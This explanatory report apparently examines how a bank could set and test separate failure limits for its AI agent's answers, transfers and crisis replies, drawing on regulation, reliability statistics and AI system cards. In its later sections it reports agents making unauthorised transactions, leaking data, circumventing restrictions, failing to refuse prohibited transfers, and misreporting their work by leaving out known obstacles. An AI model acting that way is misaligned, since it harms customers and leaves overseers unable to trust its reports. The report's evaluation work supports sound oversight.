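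**Permitted and prohibited actions.** Every profile lists the classes of action the agent may and may not use. In one example, an agent that deals with problem payments may read, analyse, draft and write internal notes, but may not move money or contact customers. The lists have to match what the agent's credentials allow. If a bank's policy limits an agent to reading data but its credentials also let it write, the profile has to record the conflict, and the claim fails if writing is outside the permitted classes, regardless of how the agent usually behaves.

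A **floor** is a condition the agent must meet however well it performs on average. The floors for an agent that reviews alerts about possible financial crime include never trying to file a report or contact a customer, never inventing facts in its drafts, and reliably recognizing cases outside its remit. An agent that misses any floor cannot have a profile. If crisis replies had a floor, the bank could not use millions of correct answers about fees to offset failed crisis conversations.

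**Assurance levels.** At level 1, the bank compiles the profile from its own documents and settings without running the agent. At level 2, it tests the agent in its own environment. At level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. The bank can reach different levels for autonomy, setting, actions and controls, but the overall level is the lowest of the four. If an independent assessor tested the permitted actions but the bank only asserted how much autonomy the agent had, the whole profile would be level 1. A higher assurance level means there is better evidence about how the agent behaves, whereas a higher SIL means fewer failures.

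A profile usually becomes void after a new setting, a new class of more consequential actions, the removal of an important control, a new way for agents to delegate to each other, or any change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter behaviour the bank has tested. A model update could therefore put the profile for the bank's whole assistant on hold, including transfers and crisis replies. Both worked examples in the draft also expire after a month even if nothing changes.

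The largest gap is the lack of numerical floors. In both worked examples, the agent's recognition of cases outside its remit has to be "above the mandatory threshold", but Hsu and colleagues give no figure, only saying that the floors should be in place before testing starts. The strength of "No attempted prohibited action", which looks like a limit of zero, depends on how many tests the agent goes through, and the right number of repetitions is one of their open research questions. The bank would still have to work out its own failure rates, for example with Rule A or Rule B.

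The scheme is also untried. The planned programme will first test whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words. If they put it in different classes, the limits for those classes would mean little.

### What financial regulators say

On 24 November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers banks, technology providers and social media platforms. Whether a company needs permission to operate depends partly on what its agent does. According to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026), a company has to examine which of its activities need authorisation once its agent goes from giving information to moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions.

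A bank already has authorisation, so it must show that it controls the agent. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that banks and their senior managers remain responsible even when another company supplies the AI. They must understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, in real time and under stress. The Consumer Duty, an existing set of FCA rules, also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm, which arguably includes a badly handled crisis conversation as well as a misdirected payment.

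The FCA also asks banks to consider whether they should accept payments ordered by a customer's own agent at all. Banks that do need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has agreed to and what the agent may do. Banks could therefore ban one type of action, similar to the bans the four American firms announced in October.

The FCA's advice to consumers describes several ways to authorise an agent, including approving every transaction and letting the agent act within limits the customer has set beforehand, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). Preset limits let the customer control how much money is at risk, but not how often the agent makes mistakes. A limit of €200 a week caps the loss, but the agent could still pay the wrong person once in 500 transfers or once in 50,000.

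Albu's account of the guidance mentions no numerical failure limits, though more detail may follow. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA has since outlined good and poor practice and said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA had already said in March that it would consider whether payment rules need to change for agents, according to *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (Payment Expert, 2026).

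Singapore has concentrated on checks made while the agent is working. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). According to Hsu and colleagues, a system following SAFR checks the agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds before an action goes ahead. It also keeps a log that shows any tampering. SAFR therefore covers run-time thresholds, not tolerable failure rates.

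American banking regulators have moved in the other direction. Their April 2026 guidance on model risk management, SR 26-2, covers how banks check the models they rely on, for example to decide who gets a loan. It excludes generative AI and agents, and refers banks to their broader risk management for these. Hsu and colleagues say this gives banks more flexibility but leaves a gap in what supervisors expect. They have an interest in saying so, since their profile is meant to fill that gap. Still, a bank that wants a limit for its AI transfer agent will have to derive one itself.

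### General schemes and expert opinion

Partnership on AI's scheme for deciding how closely to monitor an agent, which is not specific to finance, considers stakes, reversibility and affordances, meaning what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools, remembers earlier sessions and plans over many steps needs more monitoring than one with a fixed set of tools and no lasting memory. The bank could therefore make transfers safer by giving the agent a single payment tool with fixed fields, although each transfer would still be irreversible.

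This scheme deals with crisis replies better than the twelve action classes do. Partnership on AI counts any task that affects a person's health, safety or wellbeing as high-stakes, whether or not the agent uses a tool. But the scheme does not explain how to combine its factors. Emailing meeting invitations, for example, is a low-stakes scheduling task but cannot be undone, so it is unclear how much monitoring the agent needs. The scheme helps the bank decide where to monitor most closely, but not how many failures to allow. Monitoring can also cost about as much as running the agent.

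Broader AI rules do not provide failure rates either. Hsu and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act sorts AI uses by risk and imposes duties such as human oversight, but does not measure how reliably a particular agent works. The risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST has no metrics or thresholds.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in September and October 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Participants generally agreed that different thresholds should serve different purposes, such as deciding whether a system needs more scrutiny or whether a company may release it. They also agreed that not every threshold should depend on the model itself, and that some could depend on where people use the system or how much autonomy it has.

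None of the 98 statements was about limits for single actions. The closest was about different risk thresholds for different harms, such as money lost and lives lost. Someone who agreed with it might want separate limits for transfers and crisis replies, or one limit for the whole agent. Participants were unsure how many tiers of thresholds there should be and disagreed about how to justify specific thresholds. Schuett and colleagues warn that the survey may have given the impression that thresholds are desirable, because it had no direct question about whether they are.

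### Who assigns the class?

Separate limits create an incentive to put an action in a class with a looser limit. The experts in the survey saw a similar danger with thresholds in general. They agreed that conflicts of interest could influence how companies set and evaluate thresholds, and that companies might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them.

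European payment law leaves little room for this kind of misclassification. The Commission set the classes, and they depend on facts that the payment system already records, such as the amount and whether the customer paid by card. The provider calculates its own fraud rate, but auditors check it. A company has more freedom when it describes what its agent does. A business might call itself a technology provider to avoid needing a licence, but the FCA says the need for authorisation depends on its activities. That need can also change when a company adds a payment function to an app that previously only gave information.

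Under the Agent Reliability Profile, the institution that uses an agent also assigns the agent's classes, at least at first. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions and suppliers have reasons to choose favourable classes. Their main safeguard is to classify agents by evidence. For example, if a bank claims that staff review every important action but its logs show that staff approve everything automatically, the agent counts as more autonomous than the bank claimed. An agent without enough evidence is "unprofiled", and the bank has to fix the problem, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk. Future trials will need to test whether these safeguards work. Hsu and colleagues have also not settled who would qualify as an independent assessor or how to prevent conflicts of interest.

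Some changes of class are hard to judge. Suppose the bank delays every transfer by 30 minutes so that customers can cancel it. The bank might then argue that transfers have moved from irreversible movements of funds (A9) to bounded transactions (A8), which include trades within a cancellation window. If customers get a clear notification and cancel most wrong transfers, the delay makes transfers safer and the lower class is fair. If hardly anyone reads the notification, transfers are about as risky as before. Before using the lower class, the bank should have to show how many wrong transfers customers cancel.

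Grouping actions can hide failures, just as splitting them can. Suppose 300,000 of the bank's 500,000 transfers go between customers' own accounts and never fail, while 90 of the 200,000 payments to other people go wrong. The combined failure rate is about 1 in 5,600, which meets Rule B's limit of 1 in 5,000, but the rate for payments to other people is about 1 in 2,200. Dividing transfers into more paths, however, could give the bank a larger share of the risk budget. The bank should therefore define the paths before it measures failures, and its auditors should check any later change.

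An agent can also split an action among several helpers. If one looks up an account, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, the second might appear only to write drafts. Hsu and colleagues would record and test what the whole group can do. This group can move money, so it belongs in A9 whatever its members do individually.

On the crisis path, the agent can misclassify conversations without anyone intending to cheat. If the bank relies on the agent to label conversations, the bank will count every missed crisis as an ordinary answer. Suppose the agent misses 100 of the year's 10,000 crisis conversations and handles the other 9,900 well. The records will show 9,900 crisis conversations with no failures, although the true failure rate is 1%, a hundred times Rule B's limit.

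The bank therefore needs someone other than the agent to look for missed crises among the ordinary answers. Only about one ordinary answer in 100,000 would be a missed crisis, so reviewers who read a random sample of 10,000 would have roughly a one in ten chance of finding any. They would do better to start with conversations about debt or unusual transfers, and with those of customers who later contacted the bank in distress, though they would still miss people who showed none of these signs.

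Making the bank pay for mistakes would reduce its incentive to choose a loose class, but it is unclear who is liable. In May, the law firm Freshfields (2026) noted that there was no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. It suggested that regulators might follow the British rules for customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. Under those rules, the customer's bank must refund most of these losses up to £85,000, and the receiving bank pays half of the refund. Similar rules for agents would give the bank a financial reason to keep wrong transfers rare, but they would do less for crisis replies, where the worst harm is not financial.

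## How much testing each failure rate needs

Suppose the bank tests its assistant on 1,000 crisis conversations and the assistant fails none of them. Its true failure rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30 failed crisis responses a year. Rule B allows one. The stricter the limit, the more tests the bank needs to show that a path meets it.

### The number of clean tests

If each use of a path fails with probability p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank wants this chance to be 5% when p is exactly at the limit, so that an agent that misses the limit passes at most one time in 20. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

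n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. A clean run of that length gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p.

| Path | Limit under Rule B | Tests if none fails | Tests if one fails | Limit under Rule A | Tests if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1% | 300 |
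| Transfers | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 | 24,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Crisis responses | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 1 in 5,000,000 | 15,000,000 |

The bank's customers ask 600 questions in about half an hour and make 15,000 transfers in 11 days, but they take three years to have 30,000 crisis conversations. Testing Rule A's crisis limit would take 1,500 years of crisis conversations. In general, a path that may fail k times a year needs 3/k years of normal use to test, so evidence is scarcest for the paths allowed the fewest failures.

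Public safety tests are far smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 73% chance of getting through StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests without a failure. Even a clean result on 2,100 prompts, the largest set it reviews, shows only that the rate is below about 1 in 700.

The bank needs a longer run if it wants to allow one failure. The chance of seeing at most one failure in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which drops to 5% when n is about 4.74/p. Allowing two failures takes about 6.3/p tests. The bank has to choose the length of the run in advance. If it plans 30,000 crisis tests, sees one failure and then extends the run to 47,400, an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

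An agent that meets the limit can also fail the test. If its true failure rate on the crisis path were 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 285,000 conversations.

### Dividing a fixed test budget

Rule B's three limits need about 45,600 tests in total. If the bank split these equally, each path would get 15,200, and if no test failed, the bank could conclude that each path's failure rate was below about 1 in 5,000. That limit is 25 times stricter than answers need and just strict enough for transfers, but only half as strict as the crisis path needs. The same failure rate can cost €4,000 a year in bad answers or €197,000 a year in failed crisis responses, so an equal split gives the weakest assurance where a failure does the most harm.

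The bank should instead divide the tests in proportion to 1/p, where p is each path's limit. Under Rule B, this means 25 transfer tests and 50 crisis tests for every test of an ordinary answer.

The bank could instead split the tests to minimise the total loss still possible after clean results. If V is the loss if every use of a path failed, the possible loss on that path after n clean tests is about 3V/n. By Lagrange's method, n should then be proportional to the square root of V, which gives 3,500 tests to answers, 17,400 to transfers and 24,700 to crisis responses. The total possible loss would be €225,000 instead of €300,000. But the bank needs 30,000 tests to show that the crisis path meets its limit. If it set that limit to protect people in crisis, it should allocate the tests according to the limits.

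With only 5,000 tests, a proportional split would leave every path far short of the number it needs. It would be more useful to run 600 on answers, which could then go into service, and at least 300 on crisis conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 1%. The other 4,100 could go to transfers. If none failed, the bank could be 95% confident that transfers fail less than once in about 1,400 uses, which might justify a limited release. Staff would keep handling crisis conversations.

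Some tests also take longer to grade than others. Software can compare a payment order with the correct payee and amount, but a trained person may have to read each crisis reply. At ten minutes each, 30,000 replies would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three people.

Choosing the hardest test cases finds faults sooner but distorts the measured failure rate. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of picking tasks from ten agent benchmarks. For one coding agent, 100 tasks spread across different categories gave a success rate within 0.8 percentage points of the result on all 500, and cut the cost from $225 to $47. When another AI model picked the tasks it judged hardest, 53% of them exposed failures, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks. No method was best for both purposes, so the bank needs a random set to measure the failure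 rate and a separate set of hard tasks to find faults.

### From one step to a whole task

An agent may take many steps to complete one transfer, such as reading the request, searching for the payee and checking the balance. If each step fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of k steps fails is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For 20 steps that each fail 0.1% of the time, this is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. If every transfer with a failed step went wrong, the bank would make 9,900 wrong transfers a year, 99 times as many as Rule B allows.

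The 2% figure assumes that steps fail independently and that the agent never corrects itself. The true figure is lower if errors cluster in the same few tasks or the agent corrects a wrong payee before it sends the order.

For a 20-step transfer to fail at most once in 5,000 times, each step could fail only about once in 100,000 times. Showing that would take 300,000 steps without a failure, the same number as in the 15,000 clean transfers needed to show the overall rate directly. Testing steps separately doesn't reduce the amount of testing, and it misses faults that appear only when steps interact. The bank should count whole transfers and whole crisis conversations.

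### What breaks the count

The formula requires independent tests. Suppose the bank gets its 30,000 crisis tests by running 300 scripts 100 times each. If the agent always fails on 1% of possible scripts, there is a 5% chance that the bank's 300 include none of those, and repeating the 300 doesn't change that. Passing every test would therefore show that the rate of this kind of failure is below 1%, not below 1 in 10,000.

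AI companies' published results can have the same problem. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that one OpenAI result concerns repeated attempts at a single task, and that a Gemini report counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. Neither set of attempts can be counted as independent trials in the formula. A reported 0% may not mean zero failures if the company doesn't give the number of tests or explain its rounding.

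Repeating a test is still useful for studying a particular script. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but 74% at least once when it gave 10,000 replies to each. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single run of Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the majority verdict of 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. But *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates for one prompt settle after about 20 to 50 runs. To measure the failure rate of a whole path, the bank should generally use an extra test on a new conversation instead of repeating an old one.

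Test conversations also have to resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a result from one environment to another. Language models are especially sensitive to changes in environment. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request can change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

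The bank can correct for a known difference between its tests and real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) weights each failure by how common that kind of task is in real use compared with the test. If indirect hints make up 20% of real crisis conversations but 50% of the tests, a failure on a hint counts as 0.4 of a failure and any other failure counts as 1.6. But the bank has to know the 20% figure, which is difficult when its agent tends to miss hints.

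Automatic graders also make errors. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a language model judging agents' behaviour sometimes passed a task as safe although fixed rules had detected harm, such as a leaked document. If a grader misses a random 20% of failures, the bank needs 25% more tests, for a total of 37,500 on the crisis path. If it misses every failure of one kind, such as replies that sound warm but ignore what the customer said, more tests will not reveal them.

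The bank also has to restart the count after every model update, even one meant to fix a fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can add a new fault of any size, and that only another long run without failures can restore confidence. The bank would have trouble collecting three years of crisis conversations on one version of a model that its supplier replaces several times a year. It could replay past conversations through each new version, an approach that Li and colleagues say other researchers have proposed, but a recorded customer can't respond to the new model's replies.

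A failure rate measured on random inputs is almost useless for predicting losses from attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately. An agent may misread only one invoice in 10,000, but a criminal who finds the wording that confuses it can send the same invoice to every customer. Against attackers, the bank needs gates such as spending caps, and it has to test them by having people try to get past them.

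### Why testing cannot show ultra-low rates

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer can conclude from a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer starts with no other information, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So after 30,000 crisis conversations without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 30,000 will include one. For even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to see it run that long without failing.

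Finding and fixing faults helps less over time, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 6,380 units of testing and 1,054 units after 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing made the program less than four times as reliable. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

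*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a flight system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli also show that testing the parts separately does not avoid the problem. The bank could show a 1% error rate for its model with 300 clean tests and a 2% miss rate for its gate with 150. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 5,000 after 450 tests instead of 15,000, but only if the model and the gate fail independently. To check that, the bank would have to measure how often they fail together. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million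 inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that people use rarely but engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough for the same target. The crisis path has about 27 conversations a day, and the bank could simulate thousands at once, so running 15 million is conceivable. But experts would also have to judge whether each reply was right, which would take 2.5 million hours at ten minutes a reply.

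In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the grader can be trusted. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴, that other writers attribute to them, because what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

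Under Rule B, the bank can easily test whether answers and transfers meet their limits, but it can only just test the crisis limit. Rule A's crisis limit is too strict for the bank to credibly show that the agent meets it. Under British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If they needed a lower failure rate, they had to add separate protection.

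### Prior evidence

The bank may have good reasons to trust an agent before testing it, and a Bayesian calculation can include them. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, prior evidence works like clean tests the bank has already run. If the record of a very similar earlier version counts as 20,000 clean crisis conversations, 10,000 new ones are enough to reach 95% confidence.

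The figure of 20,000 is hard to justify. Nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and a supplier's past success is weaker evidence than it seems. If its last five models all met the limit and the bank knows nothing else, the expected chance that the next one will is (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining evidence supports only somewhat stronger claims. The bank should write down its prior before testing and show how the result changes if the prior is given no weight.

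### Sampling aimed at rare failures

Most replies collected in plain testing are fine, so it takes many of them to measure a low failure rate. Importance sampling makes failures more common, then corrects the estimate to account for this. Angell and colleagues adjust a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful replies more often. They collect replies from this unsafe version and weight each one by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose 5 of 500 replies are failures, and the original model was 100 times less likely than the unsafe version to write each of them. The estimated failure rate is then 5/500 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

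*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) goes much further by changing the model's weights. It estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion, and for one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, its method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The estimates were still rough, with errors of up to about a factor of 16 in 95% of repeated runs on the smaller of the two models tested. Both models were tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids building a second model by sampling from the original and regularly shifting effort towards half-finished replies that seem more likely to end in failure.

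All three methods need access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents its model would need the supplier to run them. They also estimate how often the model fails on a given message, so the bank would still need a representative set of messages to work out the failure rate of the path.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the variation between messages. They estimate the probability q that each test query produces a bad output, even if none has appeared yet, and look at the ten riskiest queries. The risk of the worst query in a set, measured as −ln(−ln q), rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending that line forecasts the worst query's risk in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the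 actual value.

That is accurate enough to warn the bank of trouble but not to show that it meets a limit, since the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way, and an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 could really be 1 in 1,000. The method also assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and it does not cover attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest also running it on live traffic, where it could warn of a failure before one happens.

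### Deciding when to stop testing

A test that can only pass or fail forces a decision even when there is too little evidence. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". The agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is above the required level, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise needs more tests. If the required level is 85%, 45 successes in 50 runs are inconclusive but 180 in 200 are a pass, although the success rate is 90% in both cases.

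If the test results are inconclusive, the bank might still release an agent whose answers are probably good enough, since the bank can correct most bad answers later. But it might keep the crisis path closed until that path passes.

Bhardwaj also uses sequential testing, which checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. To distinguish a 90% success rate from 80%, a fixed test needs 109 runs, while a sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. This suits quick checks after a supplier silently updates a model. It saves fewer runs when the limit is 1 failure in 10,000, because a good agent still needs tens of thousands of clean runs to pass. A bad agent takes far fewer runs to reject, since one that fails 1% of crisis conversations will have its first failure after 100 tests on average.

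Li and colleagues ask when testers have seen enough kinds of failure. Their method puts an upper limit on the probability that the next session will contain a new kind. It builds on a technique biologists use to estimate how many animals belong to undiscovered species. If many kinds of failure have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. The guarantee holds whenever testers stop, so they can check the limit after every session.

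On real coding sessions, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring this probability below 10%. When an automatic grader did most of the checking, it needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions. The 10% limit is a thousand times looser than the bank's crisis limit, and the method gives a new kind of typing error the same weight as a new way to fail a suicidal customer. The method would still help the bank decide whether its list of known failures is complete enough, if the bank applies it to each path separately.

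### Staged release

The bank can also collect evidence from real use while limiting the harm. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could have looser requirements early in their working life, as long as people openly treat this as a decision about acceptable risk. Suppose the bank first offers transfers to 10% of its customers, who together make 50,000 transfers a year. An error rate of one in 500 would cause 100 wrong transfers a year, which is Rule B's limit for the whole bank. About 1,500 clean tests would be enough to start, and in under four months these customers would make the 15,000 transfers needed for a full release.

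The pilot customers could face ten times the normal risk on each transfer, so the bank should tell them and refund any losses. It cannot make the same offer to people in crisis. A pilot would also collect too few crisis conversations, because 10% of customers have only 1,000 a year and the bank would need 30 years to reach 30,000.

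## Controlled tests of agents, compared by type of action

In published tests, an agent can be nearly perfect at one kind of action and fail often at another, so averaging the results would obscure both. In a July 2025 test, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asked for permission before every financial transaction, but it failed to refuse 11% of the high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, that it should have refused.

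### Refuse, confirm and watch

Both figures come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model or product. ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and read a user's connected accounts, such as Google Drive. OpenAI used different safeguards for different actions.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse some tasks whatever the user wanted, including gambling, buying regulated goods and making account transfers. The agent had to ask the user to confirm before it took actions that change something outside the chat, such as making a purchase or sending an email. In sensitive places, such as a mailbox or bank account the user had logged in to, a feature called Watch Mode paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

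| What the agent should do | Kind of action | How often it did so |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | All relevant actions | 91.0% |
| Ask first | Financial transactions | 100.0% |
| Ask first | High-stakes messages | 99.9% |
| Ask first | Changes to permissions, such as who can open a document | 100.0% |
| Refuse | High-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89.0% |
| Refuse | Prohibited financial tasks, such as gambling | 97.0% |
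| Refuse | Invasions of privacy | 98.5% |

The agent asked most reliably before the actions that could do the most harm, as it should if each path has its own limit. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because OpenAI says many of the failures behind the 91% were errors in the test.

The newer agent was worse at refusing high-stakes financial tasks than Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, which had refused 98% of them when it ran on the model o3. If a bank banned transfers only by training its agent to refuse them, and its customers' requests resembled OpenAI's test, about 55,000 of 500,000 requests a year would get past the ban. Confirmation and Watch Mode might stop some of these, but OpenAI does not report how many prohibited transfers got past all three protections. The bank would do better to give the agent no access to the payment system.

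The scores are also not precise enough to show whether the agent meets the bank's limits. A score of 100.0% could be rounded up from 99.95%, which would mean 250 unconfirmed transfers a year at the bank. OpenAI does not give the number of cases behind the percentages. It says the agent passed all 8 manual tests for accidentally sharing sensitive data, but an agent that fails such tests 31% of the time has a 5% chance of passing all 8. A confirmation also helps only if the customer reads it, which these tests don't measure.

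### The confirmation test a year later

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes results from a similar confirmation test. It covers the flagship model, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before a financial transaction | 100% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Asks before a high-stakes message | 98% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
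| Asks before other relevant actions | 94% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Avoids overwriting the user's data | 88% | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Avoids overwriting and completes the task | 44% | 44% | 37% | 32% |

For the last two rows, testers placed a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace and checked whether the agent overwrote them. An agent that does nothing would get a perfect score for avoidance, so OpenAI also reports how often the agent finished the task correctly without overwriting anything. Sol did as well as GPT-5.5 on this combined measure, although it was slightly worse at avoidance alone. OpenAI gave earlier models extra instructions to be careful but relied on training for GPT-5.6, so the results don't reflect differences between the models alone.

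Luna was the most reliable of the three at asking before a transaction and the least reliable at preserving data. A bank that wanted an agent for both payments and record-keeping would need to consider both results.

Failing to ask for confirmation on 2% of transfers can use up a whole risk budget. Suppose the bank's model gets 1% of transfers wrong and, independently, fails to ask about 2%. Then 100 wrong transfers a year would go through without confirmation, which is the most Rule B allows. The wrong transfers that customers approve by mistake would push the total over that limit.

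### Counting bad outcomes instead of questions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests that measured what happened to the user's money and data, as well as whether the agent asked first. Testers had agents work in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software. They made the tasks deliberately hard, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely.

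Each model did the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
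| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weaker security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

With the policy, Astra had an overall rate of 3.0%, but it made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tasks and took no destructive actions. The policy's effect also varied widely between paths. It cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths and its data leaks by less than two-fifths, and it barely changed Astra's data leaks. A bank that added such a policy would have to measure its effect on each path.

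These results are not comparable with the confirmation scores. Sol requested confirmation before 98% of financial transactions in the July test, yet it made unauthorised ones in 7.4% of the relevant tasks in September, even with the policy. The September tasks were designed to mislead the agent, and a model that treats an action as already approved may not request confirmation. So Astra's 4.3% does not mean it is less careful than ChatGPT agent, which had a confirmation score of 100%.

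The September rates don't predict everyday failures either, because most requests are easier than the test tasks. But even rare difficult requests can matter. If one in 200 of the bank's transfers, or 2,500, were as hard as these tasks, Astra would get about 108 of them wrong, slightly more than Rule B allows for all transfers.

Headline figures can vary between test runs. In promotional material for Astra, OpenAI says the model produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Based on the overall rates in the system card, the reduction compared with Sol was 82% without the policy and 63% with it. The 89% figure may come from a different version of the test.

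OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. At the bank, such an agent could tell a customer her rent is paid when the payment system has rejected the order.

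### Tests on ordinary work

OpenAI also tried to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. It took coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models, simulated how a new model would handle them, and used automatic labels to flag misbehaviour by severity. In the results for 50,319 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol received a flag at severity level 3 or above on 0.131%, and the newer GPT-6 Sol on 0.083%, or about one in 1,200. Flags at levels 1 and 2 were far more common, at 19.67% and 14.80%.

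Almost all the failures counted in a single rate for these tasks would be minor flags. GPT-6 Sol was less likely than its predecessor to ignore instructions or deceive users, but it was flagged more often for data leaks. A bank that tested only whether an updated agent followed instructions would conclude that the update was safer and miss the increase in leaks.

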